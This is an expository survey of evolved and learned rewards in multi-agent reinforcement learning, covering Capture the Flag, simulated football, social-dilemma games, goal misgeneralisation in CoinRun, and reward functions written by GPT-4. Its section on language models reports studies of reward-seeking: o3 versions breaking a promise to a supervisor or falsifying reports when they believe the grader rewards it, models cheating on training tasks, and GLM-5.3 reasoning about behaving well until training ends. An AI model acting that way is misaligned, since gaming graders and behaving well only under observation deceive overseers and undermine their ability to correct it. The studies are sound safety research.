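Selection counted a draw as half a win, so the expected result is 0.5 + 0.5 × (P(win) − P(loss)), which ranks policies in the same order as P(win) − P(loss). A perfectly aligned reward would therefore weight scoring and conceding equally, use discount factors close to 1 for both, and give zero weight to the other two channels. In Capture the Flag, no table of event rewards could match the outer criterion in this way.

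By this standard, the rewards did not move steadily towards alignment. The lower weight on running and the longer horizon for goals were steps towards it, but the early fall in the conceding penalty was a step away. Suppose a team can attack with both players or keep one back:

| | Both attack | One stays back |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of scoring first | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Chance of conceding first | 0.45 | 0.10 |
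| Expected result | 0.525 | 0.65 |
| Reward with no conceding penalty | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Reward with an equal penalty | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Without the penalty, the reward favours the plan that wins less. But the agents improved quickly while the penalty shrank. This is consistent with the optimal reward problem, in which the best reward for a weak learner need not resemble the outer criterion. A player that can't yet defend learns little from a penalty for conceding. Conceding also ends the match and stops the running rewards, so a beginner may have had a reason to avoid it even without an explicit penalty.

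The later reward was also only partly aligned. In recorded matches, the two frequent channels made up most of an agent's predicted return until one team gained a clear advantage, after which scoring and conceding made up most of it.

It is also uncertain how much selection contributed to these changes. Liu and colleagues repeated one experiment three times, reasoning that important settings should change in the same way each time. They name the learning rate of the value estimates and the weight that encourages varied actions as consistent, but they do not name any reward weight. They also had no control population in which reward weights stayed fixed while PBT tuned everything else.

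Another useful control would be to copy agents at random, to show how far the weights drift by chance. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) includes such a neutral condition in an experiment on evolving instructions for language models.

### Football with humanoid bodies

In a larger DeepMind project, Liu, Lever and colleagues later gave the footballers humanoid bodies with 56 controllable joints (*From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, 2021). The players first learned to move by imitating recordings of people, then trained in drills such as dribbling and shooting. For full matches, PBT again evolved weights and discounts for four reward channels. The published analysis tracks the players' behaviour rather than changes in the weights, so it cannot confirm the trends from 2019.

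The designers changed one reward by hand so that only the player closest to the ball on each team earned it for running towards the ball. In the 2019 experiment, both teammates could earn this reward at once, and selection reduced its weight. The new rule prevented much of the conflict this caused. Teammates still crowded around the ball for roughly the first day of training, before one began to leave the ball to the other and run upfield.

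In one passage of play that Liu and colleagues analysed, most of the trained agent's predicted return still came from running to the ball, though the contribution from scoring became significant around a shot. Agents can evidently learn to divide the work and pass even when they expect most of their reward to come from running to the ball.

Liu and colleagues also tried rewarding teamwork directly, with one reward for kicking towards a teammate and another for spreading out to control the pitch. Players trained with these rewards did worse overall than players with the original four channels, and the ball moved towards the opponents' goal about 30% more slowly on average. The extra rewards gave PBT more settings to tune, and Liu and colleagues suggest that its population of 16 may have been too small. Players rewarded only for scoring and conceding did far worse still, and could not get up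 after a fall.

Both players on a humanoid team were copies of the same agent, so an agent couldn't get a good score by relying on a better teammate, as it might in a few matches with random partners. But in both football experiments, teammates won or lost together, so selection never favoured a player for doing well at its teammate's expense.

### Cleanup and Harvest

Players in the second 2019 experiment did not share a result in this way. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, studied social dilemmas, in which each player gains by doing something that leaves everyone worse off if all do it. They used two grid games, each with five players and 1,000 steps per episode. Players earned 1 point for each apple they collected.

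In Cleanup, apples grow in a field while waste builds up in a separate body of water. Apples grow more slowly as waste increases, and stop growing once it passes a certain level. A player has to leave the field to clean the water, which earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and never grow back once an area is bare. A player that picks every apple in reach does well for a short time, but the group collects fewer apples over the episode.

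Players can also tag one another. A tag takes 1 point from the tagger and 50 from the target, so players can use it to punish those who clean too little or pick too much.

### A reward based on what others earn

Each player received its points plus an internal reward from a very small neural network. The network's input f contained five numbers, one for each player, with the player's own number first. In the more successful version, each number was a fading record of that player's recent points:

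new record = 0.975 × old record + points at this step

The network had two hidden nodes and computed

u(f) = v₁ × max(0, w₁·f + b₁) + v₂ × max(0, w₂·f + b₂)

Here w₁ and w₂ each contain five weights, and the whole network has fourteen parameters. Evolution, not reinforcement learning, set all of them. A mutation added or subtracted 0.1, so a parameter could change sign, unlike the event weights in Capture the Flag. Wang and colleagues therefore did not have to decide in advance whether another player's success should count as good or bad.

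A single node is enough to reward a player for other players' success. Each apple eaten adds 1 to a record, and this contribution fades gradually, summing to 40 over time. If v₁ is 0.01, v₂ and b₁ are zero, and every weight in w₁ is 1, each apple that someone else eats is worth a total of 0.4 to the player, without discounting. Cleaning can then increase the player's own reward, as long as the new apples appear soon enough.

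Two nodes with opposite signs can reward moderation. Let x be the sum of the five records and suppose

u = 0.02x − 0.05 × max(0, x − 12)

The reward is 0.20 at x = 10 and peaks at 0.24 at x = 12. It falls back to zero at x = 20, so the network gives players no reward when the group strips the field.

In the best networks evolved for Cleanup, one of the two output weights ended near zero, but in those for Harvest, both were large and had opposite signs. Wang and colleagues suggest that players in Cleanup only needed to find others' rewards rewarding, while players in Harvest also needed something to discourage overpicking.

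### Individual and shared reward networks

Wang and colleagues compared two ways of selecting the reward networks. In the individual version, each of the 50 agents had its own reward network. PBT scored each agent on its own points, averaged over many episodes. Successful agents passed on their policy and reward networks together.

In the shared version, reward networks formed a separate population. Each episode drew five policies and one reward network, which all five players used. PBT still scored each policy on its own player's points, but scored the reward network on all five players' combined points. Because the network was constantly paired with new policies, it could not score well by suiting one particular player.

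They also compared two ways of forming groups. Random matching grouped any five agents. Assortative matching ranked agents by recent cooperation and grouped those with similar ranks. In Cleanup, the ranking was based on how often an agent had cleaned in its last episode. In Harvest, agents ranked higher if they had earned less than their group's average, a rough measure that also makes an incompetent agent look cooperative.

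The results for networks based on recent points were:

| Reward network | Matching | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | About 0 points per group | About 400 |
| None | Assortative | No better | No better |
| Individual | Random | No better | Moderately better |
| Individual | Assortative | Very high | Very high |
| Shared | Random | Very high | Very high |

In Harvest, a group gets about 400 points if everyone picks as fast as possible. The shared networks did as well as a reward that earlier researchers had written by hand to penalise unequal earnings. Agents also tagged less in Harvest with shared networks than with individual ones.

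Assortative matching had no effect without a reward network, presumably because the agents never learned to cooperate. Reinforcement learning trained them only on their own points, and cleaning earns no points.

A second version of the reward network used each player's predicted future points instead of its recent ones. It was less stable and generally did worse, probably because the predictions were poor until the players had learned to make them.

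The reported error ranges describe differences among agents in a population, not among repeated experiments, so they don't show how reliably a new population would reach the same result. The networks also had perfect information about what every player earned, which real groups rarely have.

### Why group returns favour different rewards

A simple calculation explains the pattern. Suppose a reward makes its owner clean. Cleaning costs the cleaner 10 apples it could have picked, and gives each of the five players, including the cleaner, 6 more apples. The effect on the score depends on who has the reward and whose apples count:

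| Who has the cleaning reward | Whose apples count | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| One player | Its own | 6 − 10 = −4 |
| One player | The group's | (5 × 6) − 10 = +20 |
| All five players | One player's own | (5 × 6) − 10 = +20 |
| All five players | The group's | 5 × 20 = +100 |

The first row shows the individual version with random matching. Cleaning helps the group but leaves the cleaner worse off than if it had not cleaned. Over many random groups, cleaners and non-cleaners meet equally helpful partners, so non-cleaners earn more and PBT copies them.

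Assortative matching changes who meets whom. If an agent with the cleaning reward meets m more cleaners on average than an agent without it does, the change in its own score is

6 × (1 + m) − 10

This is positive when m is greater than two thirds. With perfect sorting, m is 4 and the result is +20, as in the third row. Selection on individual points can then favour a reward that makes its owner give up some points, because the owner also benefits from other players who have the same reward.

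The third row also shows that the shared version combined two changes, giving all five players the same reward network and scoring that network on the group's points. When the players share a network, one player's points are on average a fifth of the group's, so scoring on either should favour the same networks. Sharing alone might therefore have been enough. The second row suggests that group scoring without sharing could also work, though differences between groups would make a single player's effect harder to detect. Wang and colleagues did not test either change separately.

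The period that the score covers also matters, because selection counted all 1,000 steps, while the agents, with a discount factor of 0.99, learned mostly from the next 100 or so. A lone player in Harvest could gain from a reward for restraint that helped it learn within those 100 steps to avoid the long-term loss from overharvesting. With five players, accounting for the long term isn't enough, because the others can pick the apples that one player leaves.

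Finally, the rewards that selection favours depend on whom a player has to beat. If PBT had scored players on their lead over the rest of their group, tagging would have raised a player's score. The tagger loses 1 point, but the average of the other four falls by 12.5, so the tagger's lead grows by 11.5. Selection would then favour rewards for harming others. In football, a combined score for all four players would be useless, because every win for one team is a loss for the other. Scoring each team separately encourages teammates to cooperate while keeping the competition with opponents.

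### Evolving social preferences in 2025 and 2026

Individual selection can favour social rewards when being near others directly benefits the individual. *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) simulates prey and predators that eat, reproduce and die, with no group score. Each animal inherits four reward weights, for eating, moving, being near prey and being near predators, but no policy, so it has to learn its behaviour from scratch. A reward weight therefore can't spread merely by being inherited alongside a good network.

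In most of the five main runs, prey evolved a positive reward for being near other prey. In one run that Kanagawa and Doya examined closely, two family lines coexisted for millions of steps. One stayed in groups and had little fear of predators. The other avoided both predators and other prey, and eventually became more numerous.

The evolved rewards also depended on the environment. When predators were better at catching prey, the prey evolved more fear and a stronger attraction to one another. When food was scarce, more of them evolved a dislike of company. When fixed pits replaced the predators, the agents evolved a dislike of company in every reported run. They also evolved an attraction to the pits, perhaps because uneaten food collected there. The reports leave out runs that ended in extinction, including eight of the thirteen runs in the setting with the most food.

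Selection can also favour helping relatives. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes rewarding an agent for every living agent that shares its genes, in proportion to the number of genes they share. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) is more theoretical. It lets the value that agents place on others' payoffs evolve together with their behaviour, and finds that cooperation can arise through reciprocity.

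Recent experiments with language models apply selection to instructions or strategies instead of reward weights. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players can cooperate with the other or exploit them. Selection led to a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt.

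Larger groups did worse in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Three language models wrote strategies under either a "Collective" or a "Selfish" instruction. In a simulated population of 512 users, each user tended to copy the model and instruction of users who earned more. The table gives the final share of users with the Collective instruction and, in brackets, the group's welfare on a scale from the worst possible outcome (0%) to the best (100%).

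| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying into a common fund | 40% (65%) | 11% (4%) |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 18% (57%) | 9% (23%) |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% (91%) | 19% (15%) |

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups are more likely to consist entirely of Collective players, and that the success of these groups helps the instruction spread. If half the population is Collective, a random group of 4 is all Collective one time in 16, while a random group of 64 almost never is. If these groups were the main cause, scoring each player over more games should weaken the effect, because luck in the grouping would average out. But Willis and colleagues found that the number of games made little difference.

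Reciprocity may be a better explanation. In the common-fund game, many Collective strategies contribute as long as about a third of the other players did so in the previous round. In a group of 4, that is one player, so a single contributor can keep the others contributing and benefit in return, but in a group of 64, one player's contribution hardly changes what the others do.

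## Whether a trained agent pursues the reward it was trained on

Evolved rewards shaped what the agents in Capture the Flag and football learned. After training, a network might pursue the events that used to earn reward, winning, something else, or no particular goal. This section starts with the FTW agents because their design shows where the reward entered the network.

### Where the reward sits in an FTW agent

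An FTW agent's reward table is separate from its policy network, but the network learns to predict the table's rewards and receives each one as an input on the next step.

The discount factor limits the value function to rewards within about the next seven seconds. A side task also trains the network to predict reward from sequences of three observations. Most moments in a match bring no reward, so Jaderberg and colleagues stored 800 sequences with a reward and 800 without, and sampled equally from both.

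Neither prediction is used to choose the player's actions. At each step, the network condenses what it has observed into a set of numbers, which separate output layers turn into action probabilities and a value estimate. Deleting the value layer after training would not change how the player behaves.

The reward input is different because it can affect play directly. Jaderberg and colleagues describe the agent's inputs as pixels and game points, but don't explicitly say whether they kept the reward input in evaluation matches. They probably did, since they mention no change to the network's inputs. If they set it to zero instead, the network played without a signal it had received throughout training.

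Even if the trained agents still received reward as an input, it need not have been their goal, because the input also carries information about the game. Suppose an agent's table gives 0.72 when its teammate picks up the flag and −0.90 when an opponent takes the agent's own flag. Both events may happen out of sight, so an input of −0.90 can alert the agent that its flag has been taken. The agent may then run home simply because it learned to do so after that signal.

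A frozen network would also have trouble learning a new reward table from this input. A network with memory could learn to work out during a match which events earn reward, if it had trained under many different tables. But each FTW network trained on the same table for at least 1,000 matches at a time, so this skill would have helped it little.

### What the network knew about the game

Jaderberg and colleagues examined what information the trained networks contained. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as whether the player had the flag, and applied each to five moments ranging from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future. For each of the resulting 200 features, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that estimates the answer from a weighted sum of the network's internal activity. The probes used 4.5 million game situations, and the researchers tested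 them on held-out matches.

Each probe's score is how often it ranks a random "yes" situation above a random "no" situation, so guessing scores 50%. Probes for whether both flags were lying away from their bases scored 91% on the FTW agent and 70% on an agent trained by self-play with Quake points. FTW agents first acquired information about their own base, then about the opposing base and picking up the flag, and later about tagging and teammates.

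Some of this information ended up in single neurons. In recordings of 100 matches against mid-level bots, the researchers found four neurons in the FTW agent and two in the self-play agent whose activity alone gave the right answer on more than 97% of steps. One FTW neuron was active only when the agent's teammate held the flag. After 45,000 training matches this information was spread over many neurons, and by about 200,000 a single neuron carried it.

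These results show that the network had learned a lot about the game, but they don't identify a goal. A player that seeks the flag and a player that avoids it both need to know where it is. A probe shows only that information is present, and the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers could switch on the teammate neuron when the teammate isn't carrying the flag and see whether the player starts to escort the teammate. Jaderberg and colleagues report no such experiment. Even a clear result would show only how the player responds to a situation, and several different goals might produce the same response.

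The researchers measured which parts of the picture most affected the value estimate. The flag, other players and the on-screen information were among them, and their influence depended on the situation. But the value estimate predicts reward, and a policy can steer toward something else, as researchers later found in an experiment with a simpler game.

### Three views of the reward

DeepMind's announcement of the Capture the Flag work describes the agents as having their own internal goals. The best argument for this view compares an agent's reward table to an animal's reward circuitry. Evolution, not choice, made sugar rewarding to rats, but it is still natural to say that a rat wants sugar. Like that circuitry, an FTW table belongs to one individual, passes to others along with the network, and tends to survive if its owner wins. During learning, the table corrects the agent's behaviour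 much as reward circuitry corrects a rat's behaviour when its food moves. The comparison is weaker after training ends, because a rat's circuitry keeps working for life, while a frozen FTW agent at most receives the table's output as an input.

Turner takes the opposite view in *Reward is not the optimization target*. The essay defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. In Turner's example, a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever produced the tidying, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the AI later discovers what the button does, it could press the button itself, but its training has never strengthened decisions aimed at getting the button pressed. The most direct way for it to become a reward optimiser would be to already make some decisions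 with that aim, which training could then strengthen.

One objection is that theorems show some learning algorithms always reach the policy that earns the most reward. Turner replies that the theorems require conditions real agents don't meet, such as trying every action often enough. A person who learned that way would inevitably take the most rewarding drug in the world, however far away it was.

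Turner's argument suits the FTW agents well because they used policy-gradient learning, the kind the essay addresses. Turner allows that reward-focused thinking might develop if an agent trains on many different tasks, since expecting reward would then help with all of them, but the FTW agents trained on one game. Turner also says that starting from a language model might change the result, in ways the essay doesn't analyse.

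*Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2019), describes a third possibility, called mesa-optimisation. As Langosco and colleagues summarise it, a network may learn to carry out optimisation itself, and its objective may differ from the one its designers specified. Capture the Flag gives some reason to expect this, because a network that can compare possible plans has an advantage on an unfamiliar map. Such a network needs some way to rank the plans. Training affects this ranking only through the behaviour it produces, so the ranking need not match either the reward table or the chance of winning.

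Jaderberg and colleagues designed the two-timescale memory partly to encourage planning, but nobody has shown that an FTW network compares plans. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent can pursue the wrong goal without mesa-optimisation, which they don't claim to have found in their own agents. An agent can therefore behave as if it had a third objective without representing one.

### What counts as the agent

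These views disagree partly because they apply the word "agent" to different things. It can mean the network alone, or the network together with its reward table and learning algorithm. One way to compare these systems is to disturb each one and see what its behaviour returns to:

| System | What its behaviour returns to | How long this takes |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | Whatever its learned responses lead to | Part of a match |
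| Network with its reward table and learning algorithm | The events that the table rewards | Many matches |
| Whole population with PBT | Winning | Many rounds of copying |

Suppose someone cuts a trained agent's reward for pick-ups to a tenth of its value. If the network is frozen, the agent plays as before, apart from any effect of the smaller reward input. If the network is still learning, the agent gradually stops making pick-ups that don't lead to captures. If PBT is running too, and the change makes the agent lose more often, the agent soon copies a stronger agent's network and reward table, which restores the old reward.

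It is therefore reasonable to say that the learning system has the table as its objective, even if the frozen network may not. The agents that played against people in the tournament had stopped learning, so for them the question is what the network alone pursued.

The same distinction applies to AlphaStar. An exploiter's role consisted of the opponents it trained against and the rules for resetting it, neither of which was part of its network. If a frozen main exploiter meets another exploiter instead of a main agent, it can only play the strategies it has learned. It never chose its opponents, so it could not seek out main agents. The role explains how the exploiter got its strategy, but there is no reason to think the exploiter has that role as a goal.

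The sampled strategy z is a better candidate for something the agent pursues, because the network receives it during play. A frozen main agent given a different z will tend to build different units, even with no pseudo-reward or further training. This could still be a memorised response to the input. One test would be to have an opponent destroy the second building on the agent's list as soon as it is finished. An agent that steers toward matching z should rebuild it if matching z still requires it, while an agent playing a memorised sequence would go straight on to the third.

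### Changing what counts as victory

Throughout FTW training, the team with more captures won. An agent pursuing wins and an agent pursuing captures would therefore usually have behaved the same way. To tell them apart, an experimenter could freeze the network and change the rules so that captures no longer count and, for example, the team that spends more time in the map's central room wins.

None of the thirteen events in the reward table involves the central room. If an agent trained on Quake points brings home five flags, its pick-ups and captures would have earned 5 × (6 + 1) = 35 points in training, but its team loses. If it stands in the central room instead, its team wins, though it makes no pick-ups or captures.

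A win-seeker that knows the new rule goes to the central room. An event-seeker, which steers toward captures, keeps bringing flags home, and so does a habitual agent, which repeats its responses to familiar sights. Telling the last two apart requires another change, such as moving the team's own flag from its base to a corridor. The event-seeker then carries the stolen flag to the corridor, where it can now make a capture, while the habitual agent carries it to the old spot.

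Detecting Turner's reward optimiser would require a third test, which uses the network's reward input. The experimenter could set this input to the number it normally has after a capture whenever the player stands in a certain empty corner, and set it to zero after a real capture. A player that seeks the number itself should start returning to the corner after first coming across it.

| Player | Central room decides the match | Home flag moves to a corridor | Reward input favours an empty corner |
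|---|---|---|---|
| Win-seeker | Goes to the central room | Captures in the corridor | Keeps capturing |
| Event-seeker | Keeps capturing | Captures in the corridor | Keeps capturing |
| Reward-seeker | Keeps capturing | Captures in the corridor | Goes to the corner |
| Creature of habit | Keeps capturing | Runs to the old spot | Keeps capturing |

The table changes one thing at a time, so captures still decide the match in the last two columns.

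The main difficulty is that the win-seeker has to know the rule has changed. Otherwise it keeps capturing flags and looks just like an event-seeker. An FTW network can't read the new rule as a person could, but the experimenter could train agents under several victory rules, each with its own symbol on the screen, and then test them on a new combination of familiar symbols. Without the new combination, an agent could pass the test by learning a separate habit for each symbol.

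Jaderberg and colleagues report no test that separates winning from the rewarded events. They tested the agents on new maps, in larger and smaller arenas, and in teams of one to four, but captures decided every match. In fetch, where there are no opponents, one capture should be enough to win, yet the agents kept bringing flags home. This fits an agent that pursues the rewarded events or one that acts out of habit. But an agent that pursues winning could do the same, because extra captures would not hurt its chances and it might not know that it had no opponents.

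Another test would need no new training. An agent's rewards did not depend on the score, although selection did. An experimenter could therefore start frozen agents from the same position with ten seconds left and vary only the score. If they defended more when ahead than when behind, their behaviour would be closer to win-seeking than their rewards were. The network could in principle keep track of the score, because captures by both teams appear in its reward input. For it to do so, the experimenter would have to play through the earlier captures, or replay their inputs, before the final seconds.

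The published analysis of behaviour can't answer this question, because its 56 features leave out the score and the time left.

### Coins at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues ran a test of this kind on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, beside a wall. The levels varied in other ways, so the agents had to learn to handle new obstacles.

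The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still got past enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to pursue a goal other than the one its reward specified. The reward was correct, but moving right had always led to the coin in training, and was probably easier to learn than seeking the coin.

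A success rate alone doesn't always show whether an agent pursues its reward. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar experiment in which an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the displaced coin in 59% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. A player running right often hits the coin by accident, so the 59% doesn't show that the trained agent sought it. The small difference between the agents may only mean that the trained one was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

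Varying the training levels helped if it separated the coin from the end of the level. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find coins anywhere in the level.

The varied maps in Capture the Flag provide little evidence about whether the agents sought to win, because captures counted toward victory on all of them. CoinRun agents failed to pursue something they had earned reward for, whereas the FTW table never rewarded winning. An FTW agent that ignored the central room might be pursuing exactly what its table rewarded.

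The CoinRun agents also show why a value function isn't enough to establish what an agent pursues. Langosco and colleagues compared value estimates for 950 images and found that the estimates were much higher near the end of the level but did not clearly depend on whether a coin was visible. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the value estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran through it in all 114 cases. The value function had come to assign high value to the wall and the policy just moved right, so neither matched the reward, which was for the coin.

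Langosco and colleagues also propose a way to tell a misguided goal from a habit. They take the path that a player followed and work out how probable it is on two assumptions:

p_agent(path) = Σ P(goal) × p(path | goal), summed over possible goals

p_device(path) = Σ P(policy) × p(path | policy), summed over possible policies

The first assumption is that the player is heading for some goal, and the second is that it follows some policy that need not aim at anything. The player counts as goal-directed if p_agent is higher on average. In a small grid, the researchers treated every square as a possible goal. A player that reliably went to the goal's old position had a probability of over 99.9% of being goal-directed. The probability was about 7% for a player that had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started somewhere else.

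This changes how to read the test with the moved home flag. A carrier that found its way to the flag's old spot from any part of the map would count as pursuing that spot. It would be acting from habit only if it got lost when it started from an unfamiliar place. The calculation would be hard to apply to an FTW agent, because it needs a list of possible goals with a probability for each, and it quickly becomes unmanageable in a large game.

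### Language models and their graders

Researchers can now run a version of the separation test on language models, with a better way to tell the model that the rules have changed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about their grader, the automated process that scores their answers. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

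The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety lab Apollo Research, trained models on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents that described the grader's preferences. They didn't state these preferences in the prompt because a model might recognise that as a test. In the documents for one copy of a model, the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and users preferred double ones, while the documents for another copy reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks.

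It matters that the documents contrast the grader with someone else, because a model that had read only about the grader might assume that users shared the grader's taste and adopt the style to please them. The researchers saw models make this sort of inference in early trials without a second party.

They measured the effect with the log-odds gap. If R is the rate of single quotation marks, the gap is

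logit R(grader prefers single, users double) − logit R(grader prefers double, users single)

where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. This scale keeps differences comparable when one of the rates is close to 0 or 100%.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target in nearly every case. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers blame the training rather than the method, because the original model already favoured the grader and the training did move it toward users. That is plausible, but the method still has a weaker record of recognising models that serve users.

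They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points during reinforcement learning that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions more often sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. This increase was clear in some sets of tasks and uncertain in others. The model's choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

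Another experiment is closer to the central-room test, because following the grader meant breaking a promise. The model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. One copy had read that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had read the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
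|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. The 87% was close to its rate before it read any documents, so the main change was that it kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, perhaps because honesty came up so often in both. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model had to decide whether to falsify a report.

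Models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks also shifted more toward the grader's preference. On one style of programming, the average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

These findings limit Turner's conclusion because they show that reinforcement learning can produce a model that acts on its beliefs about reward. But o3, unlike an FTW agent, began as a language model and then trained on many kinds of task, and Turner left both possibilities open. The test also doesn't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Højmark and colleagues say their definition covers both.

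Why such a trait spreads during training is a separate question. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures cause a trait to spread. A similar analysis of the FTW population might help show whether home defence spread because of the agents' rewards or because PBT copied the networks that defended well.

Researchers have also begun to change models' internal activity instead of only reading it. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Anthropic on its model Claude Fable 5, which represents the grader internally. When Anthropic's researchers pushed the model's activity away from that representation, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. This shows that the model used the information, which the FTW probes could not show.

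Some models also write about their training while working on a task, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) call metagaming in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. Late in o3's reinforcement learning, this reasoning was sometimes so elaborate that OpenAI researchers found it hard to tell whether the model thought it was in training. Written reasoning is therefore an uncertain guide to a model's goals, and a model can also act on a belief about its grader without writing it down.

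In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally considered that its answers might become training data, even in ordinary tests that did not mention training. It sometimes reasoned that if it misbehaved, training could make it or a later model more likely to misbehave again, and took this into account when deciding what to do. It seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman warn that a model could protect bad goals in the same way, by behaving well until training is over. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of metagaming and reward-seeking during reinforcement learning.

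An FTW agent's only inputs were a picture of the game, its last action and its last reward. These didn't describe the reward table, the updates to its network or the other agents that might copy it, and it had never been trained on text about them. PBT could pass an agent's habits on to later agents, but unlike GLM-5.3, an FTW agent had no apparent way to foresee this or to choose its actions because of it.

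## Wider searches for rewards and the comparison with natural evolution

In Capture the Flag, population-based training could only rescale thirteen reward weights, adjusted them only between long stretches of play, and copied them together with a trained network. Other searches differ in which rewards they can express, how often they adjust those rewards using the outer criterion, and whether a new learner inherits what earlier ones learned. These differences determine how closely a search resembles natural evolution, which some AI safety writers use as a warning.

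### Learning a reward by gradient

In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) used gradients to adjust a reward, whereas Singh and colleagues had tested large numbers of candidates. A neural network with weights η computes the reward from everything the agent has observed, done and earned during its life, which consists of many episodes, or attempts at a task. Each life begins with a random policy, so only the reward network carries anything over from earlier lives.

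The policy has weights θ and learns from the network's rewards:

new θ = θ + α ∇_θ J_η(θ)

J_η is the expected discounted sum of internal rewards in an episode. ∇_θ gives the direction in which to change the policy's weights to increase that sum fastest, and α is the learning rate. Points from the task can influence the policy only through the reward network, which takes them as input.

The outer criterion is G, the discounted sum of task points over the rest of the agent's life. To raise it, Zheng and colleagues update the reward network as follows, where β is a second learning rate:

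new η = η + β E[ G × ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s) × ∇_η θ ]

The first two factors in the brackets estimate how a small change in the policy would affect the task points. The third, ∇_η θ, measures how a small change in the reward network would have changed the policy through the first update. Their product estimates how a small change in the reward network would affect the task points.

Suppose an agent chooses between object A, worth 0.2 points, and object C, worth 0.1. Its policy has a single weight θ, and it chooses A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), initially one half. The reward network gives a reward of η for A, initially zero, and nothing for C. With α at 1, each unit of η raises θ by 0.25. Each unit of θ raises the probability of choosing A by about 0.25, and choosing A instead of C gains 0.1 points. Each unit of η therefore raises the expected points by about 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.1 ≈ 0.006, so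 the update raises the reward for A. If C were worth more than A, the product would be negative and the update would lower the reward for A.

This method overcomes a weakness of the search in Capture the Flag, where an agent's rating did not indicate which of its thirteen weights had helped. A gradient gives a direction of change for every weight in the reward network. But computing it exactly requires tracing the effect of the rewards through all the policy updates in a life, which can number in the thousands. Zheng and colleagues traced five updates at a time and used a learned prediction of future task points to account for the rest of the life. They ran 64 lives in parallel and updated the reward network 200,000 times.

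They then used the finished networks to train new agents in small grid worlds. In one, an invisible goal stayed in the same place throughout a life but moved between lives. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, then to return to it without exploring further. A standard novelty bonus kept encouraging exploration even after the agent had found the goal. In another grid, the agent needed a key to open any of three boxes. The key was worth no points, and agents trained on task points alone never learned to open a box. Agents trained on the learned reward did nearly as well as a strategy the researchers had designed by hand.

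In a third grid, objects A and C swapped values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before a swap, the network's internal reward began to penalise the agent for going to the better object, although that object still earned points. The penalty made the agent's choices more varied, so it adapted faster after the swap and earned more points over its lifetime.

The learned rewards also worked for agents unlike those used to train the reward network. Zheng and colleagues compared these rewards with RL², a method that carries a trained policy from one life to the next. RL² did better in the original conditions because its agents already knew how to move around. When the researchers swapped left with right and up with down in the agents' controls, the inherited policy did badly, but new agents could still learn from the reward network. The network also helped agents that could move diagonally and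 agents with a different learning algorithm. Zheng and colleagues conclude that rewards store knowledge of what to do, while policies store knowledge of how to do it. The FTW agents inherited rewards and policies together, so their results don't show how much a reward table alone could teach an untrained agent.

### Rewards written as programs

A language model can search a much wider space by writing rewards as computer code. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the source code of a robot simulator and a task description, and asked it to write reward functions in Python. The outer criterion was a separate task score, such as whether a pair of robot hands had passed an object from one to the other.

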